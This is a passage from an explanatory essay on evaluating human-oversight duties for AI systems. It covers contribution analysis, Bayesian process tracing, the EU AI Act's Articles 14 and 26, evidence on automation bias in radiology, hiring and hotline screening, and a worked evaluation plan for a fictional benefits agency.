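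Ton goes further and proposes that clients replace "impact evaluation" with "contribution analysis" in their terms of reference. He argues that studying only net effects misses chances to learn. His example is a Dutch programme that funded advocacy groups. Many of the groups filled their reports with counts of laws changed and publications issued, but an official at the Dutch evaluation office would have preferred to know how their strategies had developed, because that would have helped him design the next phase.

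For the review duty, the agency could similarly learn what to fix from an analysis of each link, but not from the figure of 97 alone. But a client who stopped asking for net effects might also stop asking whether the duty had changed anything. Ton's practice is less drastic than his slogan, since the courses he helps to run teach contribution analysis as a framework that includes conventional comparison methods. On that approach, the agency would stagger the start of the duty wherever it could and use contribution analysis to find out why the early offices did better.

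## Weighing evidence for and against a contribution claim

The evidence table for the review duty listed the agency's records as strong evidence and interviews with its caseworkers as weak. A second evaluator might rate them differently, and the table includes no way to settle the disagreement. Process tracing, which political scientists and historians use to explain single cases, provides one. The evaluator asks what traces a cause would have left if it had been at work, then looks for them.

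*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) combines the two methods because Mayne's six steps do not cover how to judge the strength of evidence. In its hypothetical example, a programme trains teachers to take girls' education seriously, and girls' test scores then rise. If the training caused the rise, many teachers must have attended, and girls should not be complaining widely about their teachers. A rival explanation is that a nearby garment factory closed and girls had more time to study. For this to be true, the factory must have employed many girls, and they must not have spent the freed time on housework. An evaluator who finds that no factory closed can drop the rival explanation. If the evidence rules out neither explanation, she looks for traces that only one would have left.

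### Four tests

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on two probabilities. Sensitivity is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the Type I error is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Process tracers have names for four combinations:

- A hoop test looks for evidence that is almost certain to appear if the claim is true but may well appear anyway. Failing it nearly rules the claim out, and passing it proves little.
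- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that seldom appears unless the claim is true, though it may be missing even then.
- A straw-in-the-wind test looks for evidence that is only slightly more likely if the claim is true.
- A doubly decisive test looks for evidence that is almost certain if the claim is true and rare if it is false.

The table gives typical probabilities, and the confidence of an evaluator who began with no view either way (0.5).

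| Test | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Befani and Mayne use the two probabilities to explain why interested witnesses make weak evidence. People with a stake in a project will probably praise it whether it succeeds or fails. If nine in ten caseworkers who read the files would say they do, and eight in ten who don't would say the same, then hearing it from one caseworker raises confidence that they read the files only from 0.50 to 0.53.

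Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, consider the four test names unnecessary, because the strength of evidence depends only on the ratio between its probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, once found, supports a claim exactly as much as evidence with 0.50 and 0.05. Evaluators can still use the names in planning, as a reminder to look for evidence that could defeat the claim as well as evidence that could establish it.

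### Updating confidence

Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new level of confidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a confidence of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.95 means odds of 19. If the evaluator looks for the evidence and does not find it, she subtracts from one the probability of finding it if the claim is true, and does the same with the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

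Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, insists that a claim be precise enough for evidence to count against it. "The duty led caseworkers to correct wrong refusals by reading the files themselves" is therefore a better claim than "The duty improved oversight." Two other things could explain the caseworkers' overrides. The vendor's January update may have added a warning flag to doubtful recommendations, which caseworkers reject without reading the files. Or managers may have set a target for overrides, which caseworkers meet by rejecting refusals at random. The evaluator starts by giving the claim a 0.5 probability of being true.

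She first checks whether overrides concentrate on wrong refusals. Since the update, only about one recommended refusal in twenty is wrong, so she decides in advance that the claim passes if at least half of the overridden refusals were wrong. She puts the chance of passing at 0.95 if caseworkers read the files, 0.90 if they follow the flag, and 0.10 if they are meeting a target. She thinks the last two explanations, the rivals to the claim, are equally likely, so the chance of passing if the claim is false is 0.50. Passing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 and raises her confidence to 0.66. Failing would multiply them by 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and cut her confidence to 0.09.

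Next she looks for review notes that cite facts the AI lacked, such as a payslip that never reached the software. She puts the chance of finding them at 0.50 if the claim is true, because busy caseworkers may not write down what they noticed. If it is false, she puts the chance at 0.05, because a caseworker who follows a flag or fills a quota has no such fact to cite. Finding the notes multiplies the odds by 10, to 19 to 1, and raises her confidence from 0.66 to 0.95. Finding none cuts the odds by nearly half, to 1 to 1, and returns her confidence to 0.50.

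Both pairs of probabilities come from an example by Befani in which one organisation may have influenced another's strategy. The hoop test is whether the two organisations' documents broadly agree, and the smoking-gun test is whether they share long passages of identical text.

A reader who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.1 would end at 0.68 on the same evidence. Fairfield and Charman therefore suggest that researchers report the ratios, here 1.9 and 10, so that readers can apply them to their own initial probability.

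The 0.95 is confidence that the duty contributed in the way described, not the share of the improvement it produced. According to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. The estimate of 97 corrected refusals came from counting instead.

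### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Suppose notes citing missing facts turn up only where overrides also concentrate on wrong refusals. Anyone who has seen the notes can then infer the concentration, so an evaluator who counts both counts the concentration twice. The correct ratio for the pair is 10, not 19, and her confidence should be 0.91.

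Overlap matters more when an evaluator adds up many weak pieces of evidence. Befani calculates that six independent straws, each with a probability of 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false, raise confidence from 0.50 to 0.92, and ten raise it above 0.98. Few people would guess this, because we tend to change our minds too little as evidence accumulates. So if ten caseworkers, interviewed separately, each gave a slightly informative account of reading the files, the evaluator could be nearly certain that they had read them. But if the ten had agreed at a staff meeting on what to tell her, she would have only one straw and a confidence of 0.60.

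The evidence may also overlap only if the claim is true, or only if it is false. Befani points out that employees who want a false claim to look true have more reason to agree on a story than employees who can simply describe what happened. The evaluator therefore needs to ask specifically whether the witnesses would be independent if the claim were false.

Befani usually handles overlapping pieces of evidence by treating them as a single piece and estimating its two probabilities once. Fairfield and Charman instead recommend estimating the chance of each piece given all the earlier ones. Befani has found this mostly impractical in real evaluations, partly because people give inconsistent estimates when the order changes.

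### Ranges instead of single values

Few evaluators could justify choosing a probability of 0.05 over 0.07, so Befani lets them use phrases that each stand for a range. For example, "highly confident" that a piece of evidence will not appear means a probability between 0.05 and 0.15 that it will. The evaluator then calculates the result at both ends of the range.

If the chance of finding the notes when the claim is false lies anywhere in that range, her confidence after both tests is between 0.86 and 0.95. If she also lets the chance of finding the concentration of overrides range from 0.85 to 0.95 when the claim is true, and from 0.40 to 0.60 when it is false, her confidence is between 0.83 and 0.96. If the claim failed the hoop test, her confidence would be between 0.08 and 0.27. She can report the lower end if she wants to be cautious.

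The ranges do not change the direction of the conclusion about the duty. They would matter if the agency had said it needed 90% confidence before extending the duty to other decisions.

### The health campaign in Ghana

Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, named the combined method contribution tracing. They demonstrated it on the Universal Health Care campaign in Ghana, which sought to influence national health policy. Punton and Welle, in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, count the evaluation of Oxfam Great Britain's part in that campaign among the early uses of process tracing in international development.

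The evaluators had no comparison group because a government has only one health policy, so they had to ask what evidence the campaign would have left if it had influenced that policy. Befani and Stedman-Bryce use explicit criteria to decide which data to collect and how much each item should change their confidence in the claim. They also test the claim in a symbolic "contribution trial", somewhat as a court tests a charge. They argue that this approach reduces bias, makes theories of change more precise and makes data collection more predictable.

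The Ghana case illustrates the procedure better than it supports these claims. In a report for EBA (2021), Sweden's expert group for aid studies, Befani recalls that Stedman-Bryce let her rework an existing process-tracing evaluation to see what a Bayesian version might look like. One reworked evaluation cannot show that the method makes evaluators less biased. That would require giving the same evidence to evaluators who use the method and evaluators who don't, in cases where the correct answer is known.

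### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Befani describes three forms. An evaluator may search harder for evidence of the preferred explanation, for example by interviewing the caseworkers at length but never reading the vendor's release notes. She may interpret evidence too generously, for example by treating a manager's praise for the duty as a smoking gun. Or she may forget a rival explanation.

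All three can distort the two probabilities in a predictable way. An evaluator who wants the claim to be true will tend to set both too low. A low Type I error makes the evidence she finds look stronger, and a low sensitivity makes missing evidence look less damaging. If she had set the sensitivity for concentrated overrides at 0.70 instead of 0.95, failing to find them would have left her confidence at 0.38 instead of 0.09. Befani therefore advises reviewers to be more suspicious of low values than of high ones when the evaluator or the client has a stake in the claim.

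She also recommends testing at least a handful of competing explanations and looking as hard for hoop tests as for smoking guns. If every piece of evidence in a report favours the claim, a reviewer should ask what evidence is missing.

Evaluators can also fix the probabilities before they collect any data, as a team from the consultancy Itad did when it studied how British International Investment (BII), the development finance institution formerly called CDC, attracts private investors. *Bayesian Confidence Updating*, a blog post by a member of the team, shows how hard it is to stick to such a plan. The team had drafted two versions of each claim, one that BII was "influential" in an investor's decision and one that it was "critical". In the post's example, one source calls BII influential and another calls it critical. The evaluators count each statement against the other version, and confidence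 in both claims falls to 0.27. After they drop the "critical" version and count both statements as support for "influential", confidence in that claim rises to 0.76.

The second answer is more sensible, since a critical influence is still an influence and the word "critical" should not have counted as evidence against it. But the evaluators found this mistake because the result did not match their impression of the interviews. An evaluator who rechecks her calculations only when she dislikes the result reintroduces the bias. She could avoid this by testing the logic of her claims on invented evidence before the real data arrive.

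### Zaks's critique and the replies

In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), the political scientist Sherry Zaks examines four claims that supporters make for Bayesian process tracing: that it supports causal inference when researchers move back and forth between theory and evidence, that the order of the evidence makes no difference, that it makes researchers engage fully with rival explanations, and that it prevents ad hoc explanations and confirmation bias. She grants that it offers a useful framework for back-and-forth research, but concludes that in many respects it currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Fairfield and Charman contributed to a reply that treated some of her objections as misunderstandings. In *Return to the Scene of the Crime* (2022), Zaks responded by trying the method on the simplest case, to see whether the published guidance equips a reasonable scholar to use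 it.

Fairfield and Charman are right that, mathematically, the order of evidence doesn't matter. Multiplying by 1.9 and then by 10 gives the same result as multiplying by 10 and then by 1.9. But they admit that their own estimates needed several rounds of revision, and that they might have reached different values by taking the evidence in another order. An evaluator who has just read a persuasive review note, for example, may be more generous about the next item. Two evaluators could check for this effect by working through the evidence in opposite orders.

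The choice of rival explanations is a more serious difficulty, because the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false depends on what else might be true. Fairfield and Charman rework another scholar's calculation about why leaders did not use nuclear weapons after 1945, in which the evidence is that decision-makers discussed moral constraints. With a single combined alternative, this evidence raises confidence in the moral explanation from 0.40 to 0.46. Confidence rises to 0.54 when they split the alternative into fear of retaliation and lack of military usefulness, and judge that leaders with the second motive had less reason to talk about morality.

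For the review duty, a missed detail about a rival explanation could undo most of the result. Suppose the warning flag also lists the documents that the software could not read. Caseworkers who follow the flag could copy the list into their notes, so the chance of finding notes that cite missing facts might be 0.60 under this rival, higher than the 0.50 under the claim itself. Finding such notes would then lower the evaluator's confidence slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, even though she had hoped to find them. She would have had to look at a caseworker's screen to learn about the list, because no formula would have revealed it.

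Rival explanations may also be true together. Fairfield and Charman want exactly one explanation in the set to be true, so an evaluator would have to separate "the duty alone", "the update alone" and "both". Befani tests each claim only against its own opposite, because several causes often contribute to one result. Her approach suits contribution claims better, since the update's success does not count against the duty. However, the evaluator must remember that "the duty did not contribute" then covers several different situations.

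Fairfield and Charman themselves raise the objection that the probabilities are subjective. They write that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is partly arbitrary and may disguise vague judgement with false precision, and that using ranges only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. They expect formal analysis to help most when the evidence is mixed, which is also when small changes in the estimates can reverse the conclusion.

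Befani supports this with an example in which the evaluator finds the smoking gun but the claim fails the hoop test. With the probabilities used above, the two results cancel and confidence stays at 0.50. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 for the smoking gun, and 0.97 and 0.40 for the hoop test, confidence falls to 0.13. Befani presents this as a reason to calculate confidence, because a written report might call the evidence contradictory in both cases. But an evaluator who cannot say which set of estimates is right also cannot tell whether the evidence is balanced or strongly against the claim.

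### What the numbers add

Numbers are most useful for showing where two people disagree. Suppose two evaluators both write that the review notes "strongly suggest" that caseworkers read the files. One thinks such notes would appear 5% of the time if the claim were false, and the other thinks 30%. Their final confidence in the claim is 0.95 and 0.76 respectively. The whole difference comes from that one estimate, which they can now argue about or investigate.

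Evaluators can sometimes replace the estimate with a measurement. The agency could hide the warning flag on a random sample of files. If most of the refusals that caseworkers overrode in that sample were still wrong, the flag could not have guided those overrides.

When the evidence all points the same way, Fairfield and Charman think formal analysis is unlikely to improve on a clear written argument. Formal analysis is also slow, and their formal treatment of one case took more space than an earlier article that covered that case and three others. The evaluator Rick Davies, commenting on Befani and Stedman-Bryce's paper, likes the method's transparency but worries that non-specialists will not follow it and will have to trust the evaluator's judgement, when such methods are supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

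Befani offers a way to weigh evidence without numbers. Support for a claim is strong if the evaluator has found at least one smoking gun and the claim has failed no hoop test. Support for the opposite conclusion is strong if the claim has failed a hoop test and the evaluator has looked for smoking guns and found none. If the evaluator has found a smoking gun but the claim has failed a hoop test, the evidence is contradictory and it is worth calculating probabilities. For most reports on the review duty, the evaluator could sort the evidence this way and estimate probabilities only for the two or three items that decide the conclusion, with a written reason for each.

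## Testing oversight duties

The benefits agency's review duty is invented, but the European Union has enacted duties of the same kind for "high-risk" systems in its AI Act. These systems include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and much of the software used for hiring and lending.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 places duties mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's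 output. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law waives this for police, migration, border or asylum work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They are otherwise free to organise their own resources.

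Neither article requires a person to review every output, so the benefits agency's duty is stricter than the law. Neither mentions review time or staffing, so if caseworkers get four minutes per file, whether the agency has broken Article 26 depends on what "necessary support" means. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying both articles, and these could settle the point. Until then, evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether such an office shows a failure of implementation or of theory.

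Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It treats human influence as a means to that end, so an evaluator who tests for influence should say that she is applying a standard the law doesn't state.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point to an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the deployer sets the workloads and targets that can encourage it.

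### The start dates and the baseline

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the data policy think tank FPF, lists the new dates. For systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as deciding benefit claims, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI covered by EU product legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. An evaluator who starts in October 2026 therefore has almost fourteen months to record how overseers of the first group of systems behave before the duties apply.

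Many existing systems have longer to comply. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts systems already in use on the start date unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Agencies with new software must comply in December 2027, while agencies with old software may wait, so the two groups could be compared. But they probably differ in budget and skills. An agency that dislikes the duty could also postpone an upgrade to avoid it, which would leave the least willing agencies in the comparison group the longest.

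The AI Act will also have affected the baseline. Since February 2025 providers and deployers have had to support their staff's understanding of AI, a requirement that the Omnibus softened but kept. Several other duties start on the same day as the oversight rules, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists them: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If wrong refusals fell in 2028, better data could be the reason, even if no caseworker had caught an error.

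### From the duty to influence

The theory behind the two articles is roughly as follows. The provider builds in controls and usable information. The deployer appoints capable people and gives them authority and support. Those people check outputs and reject the bad ones, and the organisation acts on their rejections. Final decisions then depend on human judgement.

For the assumptions, an evaluator can turn to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

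- Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option". One that halts a whole production line is unattractive but real.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means that she can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose it simply because nothing happens for hours.
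- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests. A racist who overrides a university's admission system whenever it ranks people of colour highly has the other three conditions and still fails.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They derived the conditions from philosophy, psychology and law, and did not test them as a set.

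The conditions match the later links of the benefits agency's chain fairly well.

| Condition | Link in the benefits agency | Closest wording in the AI Act | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The agency lets the override stand | Authority; ability to reverse an output | Follow overrides through to the letter the claimant receives |
| Epistemic access | The caseworker notices the mistake | Competence, training, correct interpretation | Seeded errors in files she has examined |
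| Self-control | She examines the file | Awareness of automation bias, support | Catch rates by hour of the shift and month of service |
| Fitting intentions | She overrides the recommendation | None | Judgements recorded before the advice, interviews |

The two articles don't mention what overseers want or what their employers reward. An agency could therefore meet every written requirement while penalising caseworkers for each override.

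### Causal power

Laboratory studies seldom test causal power, because the experimenter grants it by treating whatever the participant chooses as the decision. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, compared participants who had a meaningful choice with others who didn't. Those without one reported feeling less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This suggests that interviews can help detect a lack of power, but they won't detect a pseudo-option that appears to work on the screen. The evaluator therefore still has to trace whether overrides take effect.

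The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes one oversight failure outside the laboratory. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

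An overseer with too little time to act can be as powerless to change an outcome as one with too little authority. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by a self-driving car in 2018. The car alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision, after driving itself for almost twenty minutes, long enough for the operator's attention to lapse.

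These cases became known because they went badly, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate how often overseers lack power. But they can help the evaluator decide what to check in an agency, namely who can reverse a decision and how long that person has to do so.

### Epistemic access

The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment, reported by Dratsch and colleagues in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. It was in effect a seeded-error test, since the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%, so expertise helped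 a good deal but did not prevent a large drop.

Explaining how an algorithm works may not stop people from following its poor advice. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard such advice, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

Reviewers at work have sometimes done better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The fault served as an accidental seeded-error test on real cases.

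One plausible reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had information besides the score, including the call itself, while the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read. If so, the benefits agency should focus less on explaining the software and more on showing caseworkers documents the software never received. Two studies in such different fields can't establish this explanation, but the trial with original payslips suggested earlier would test it.

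A low catch rate can also come from reluctance. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. This framework from psychology separates how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs and how readily she objects. Suppose caseworkers in two offices both catch half the seeded errors. In the first they also reject 2% of correct recommendations, and in the second 20%. The usual measure of discrimination is

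d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The result is 0 − (−2.05) = 2.05 in the first office and 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 in the second.

Caseworkers in the first office can recognise errors but object only when they are nearly certain. More training would help them little, and the evaluator should ask what burdens or penalties they face when they override an output. Caseworkers in the second office need better information or training. The calculation assumes that the evidence for errors and for correct outputs follows two normal curves of equal spread, so it can guide the choice of remedy but is not a precise score.

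### Self-control

Sterz and colleagues observe that it can be rational to stop checking a system that is usually right. If nothing bad happens for a while, overseers may develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

Anthropic has published figures on a similar pattern among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks permission before it changes files or runs most commands. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

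Experienced users seem to have moved from approving steps to watching and stepping in. Because nobody seeded errors, nobody knows whether their oversight improved or deteriorated, or how many of the 93% of requests they approved should have been refused. The figures are evidence against an assumption behind many approval rules, that people will keep checking each step because the software asks them to. They are weaker evidence about legal duties, because Claude Code's users could switch the requests off and were mostly looking after their own work, whereas a caseworker who approves without reading can harm somebody else.

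*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology. Participants had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than fifteen seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes, or checking borderline cases and answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The enjoyable answers are not necessarily the ones the AI marks incorrectly, so a design that keeps overseers motivated still needs to be tested with seeded errors. Because the workshops had twelve participants and an artificial task, they are more useful for suggesting causes of inattention than for measuring it.

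Adding a second reviewer may not help much. If two people each catch half the errors and judge independently, together they catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If the second only confirms what the first decided, they catch 50%, and if each relies on the other, they may catch even fewer. Gaube and colleagues documented an oversight arrangement for hiring and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between its two designated overseers. Article 14 addresses this risk by requiring two separate verifications of a biometric match. An evaluator can test whether reviews are separate by withholding the first reviewer's verdict from the second in a random sample of cases.

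### Intentions and the hiring experiments

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest experiment on whether overseers correct discriminatory advice. The experiment began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who played the part of applicants. They spent five minutes adding up numbers, then played a game that showed how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

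The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Of these, 460 chose without AI, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Each participant picked one applicant from each of twelve pairs to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

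The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and did so in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. This rate is low, since someone who ignored the advice and had unrelated preferences would agree with it about half the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model, so the researchers saw aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Even so, the fair model removed the preference for women over men that the professionals showed without AI, and the generic model reversed it and also disadvantaged Italians.

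Before choosing, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and their choices followed these preferences to the same degree with a fair model, a generic model or none. By this rough measure, the AI didn't reduce their influence. Discrimination happened anyway, partly because they used that influence to favour applicants of their own nationality. An oversight duty could thus preserve human influence and still fail at the AI Act's stated aim. The measure is rough because it concerns general preferences, which participants had just seen summarised, and not their judgement of each pair.

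Thirteen of the professionals volunteered for follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own sense of fairness, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and said they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common such pressure is, and they described conflicts rather than being observed in them. But the experiment created a similar incentive, because participants earned money for choosing a productive applicant and nothing for choosing fairly.

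*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on screening résumés that also had 528 participants, found much greater deference. Participants chose candidates for sixteen occupations with recommendations from simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, they selected White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased advice even when they thought it was of low quality or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations selected candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes 13% more often.

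The gap between 55% and 90% has no single explanation, because the two experiments differ in participants, stakes and strength of bias. One likely factor is that Wilson and colleagues matched the résumés for quality, so the AI's recommendation could settle choices where participants had no strong reason to favor either candidate. This kind of bias can't be seen in any one file, because choosing either of two equally good candidates is defensible. Detecting it requires looking at hundreds of decisions together, which a caseworker or recruiter who sees one case at a time is badly placed to do.

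Both experiments refute the assumption that a person who sees discriminatory advice and is free to reject it will correct for it. The Joint Research Centre's participants even had a warning and an explanation of each recommendation. Neither experiment shows what happens when an organisation carries out Article 26 with trained staff, written criteria for overriding, feedback on results and a manager who supports dissent. The hotline study comes closer to that, but it covers one service and one kind of fault. The laboratory results are therefore not a reason for an agency to skip training its staff, and the hotline study is not proof that a vendor's customers will catch errors.

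### Do oversight duties legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world and argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the person in the loop instead of dealing with the fault. He proposes replacing them with institutional oversight, under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adoption.

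Sterz and colleagues take the criticism seriously and note the irony that many organisations buy AI because it is supposed to outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to correct it. But they read the evidence as mixed, citing operators who did catch errors and designs that helped them do so. For example, a system can offer a short set of answers that very probably contains the right one, and refer the case to a person only when the set contains more than one answer. For certain tasks, limiting people to such a set has made the combined decisions more accurate.

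This disagreement is partly about whether oversight fails because people are unsuited to the job or because it is poorly designed, which training, time and better interfaces could fix. The evidence supports a middle position, since expertise and independent information make people defer less to AI but don't eliminate deference. An oversight duty that requires neither is therefore likely to achieve little.

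Better design doesn't answer the separate legitimation claim, which is that the duty changes which systems organisations adopt. With the updated software, the benefits agency still wrongly refuses 403 people each year, after reviewers have corrected 97 errors. Suppose caseworkers without the software would wrongly refuse 300. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, the duty prevents 97 wrong refusals a year. If it bought the software only because the duty reassured the minister, the duty has led to 103 additional wrong refusals a year. No measurement of reviewers' performance can distinguish these two situations.

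An evaluator can look for evidence in the purchase records. Minutes that say the error rate is acceptable "because a caseworker checks every refusal" would support Green's argument, especially if nobody had tested the checking. A decision to buy made before anyone expected the duty would count against it. An agency may also use a sign-off to avoid a ban on fully automated decisions, which is a problem for limits on delegation.

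Green's remedy and the case for better design both call for testing whether human oversight works. The article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that the AI Act require randomised trials of human oversight during a high-risk system's conformity assessment, the check it must pass before sale, and that a system be kept out of use in its current form if oversight could not prevent its biases. The adopted text of Article 14 contains no such requirement, so an agency that wants to know whether its overseers can do the job has to arrange the test itself.

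### An evaluation plan

Suppose the benefits agency has 32 offices that all use the same software, and that the software was in service before December 2027. The law gives the agency until August 2030 to comply, provided the software's design doesn't change significantly. Lawyers would need to confirm this, because a significant change in 2028 would bring all the offices under the law at once and end any lawful comparison.

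During 2027 the evaluator records the baseline twice, some months apart, to see any existing trend. She measures how many seeded errors caseworkers catch and how often their judgement prevails when it differs from the software's. She has independent caseworkers reassess a sample of refusals. She records the time spent per file and asks the vendor for a dated list of software changes.

The agency then draws lots to choose sixteen offices that start the full duty in January 2028, with named reviewers, training, protected time and authority to override. The other sixteen start a year later. Every office has the same software, so comparing the two groups tests what Article 26 adds. To test a feature that Article 14 might require, such as a list of documents the system couldn't read, the agency can switch it on for a random half of the files in each office.

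The evaluator needs records of the system's recommendations and of reviewers' actions. The system's automatic logs cover the recommendations but may not show whether anyone opened a document, so the agency has to log reviewers' actions separately and tell staff about this. The legal minimum of six months' storage is too short for a year-long comparison, so the agency should agree on a longer period that data protection law permits. The evaluator also needs proof that each office has carried out the duty. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence. It recommends looking for the named reviewer, her decision authority, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

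The number of seeded errors needed depends on the effect the agency expects. Suppose caseworkers catch 30% of errors at baseline and the agency hopes for 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the evaluator needs about 160 seeded errors per group if results are independent. Colleagues in one office share habits, however, so their results are correlated. With 20 errors per office and a within-office correlation of 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 312 errors, or 16 offices, per group. As before, no seeded error may reach a real claimant.

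Someone outside the agency's management should conduct the interviews. The interviewer should ask caseworkers about the last time they disagreed with the software, what they did, who noticed and what happened next. Asking caseworkers whether they feel able to override the software encourages them to give the answer their employer wants. Supervisors should answer the same questions, and the evaluator can then look up the cases both groups describe.

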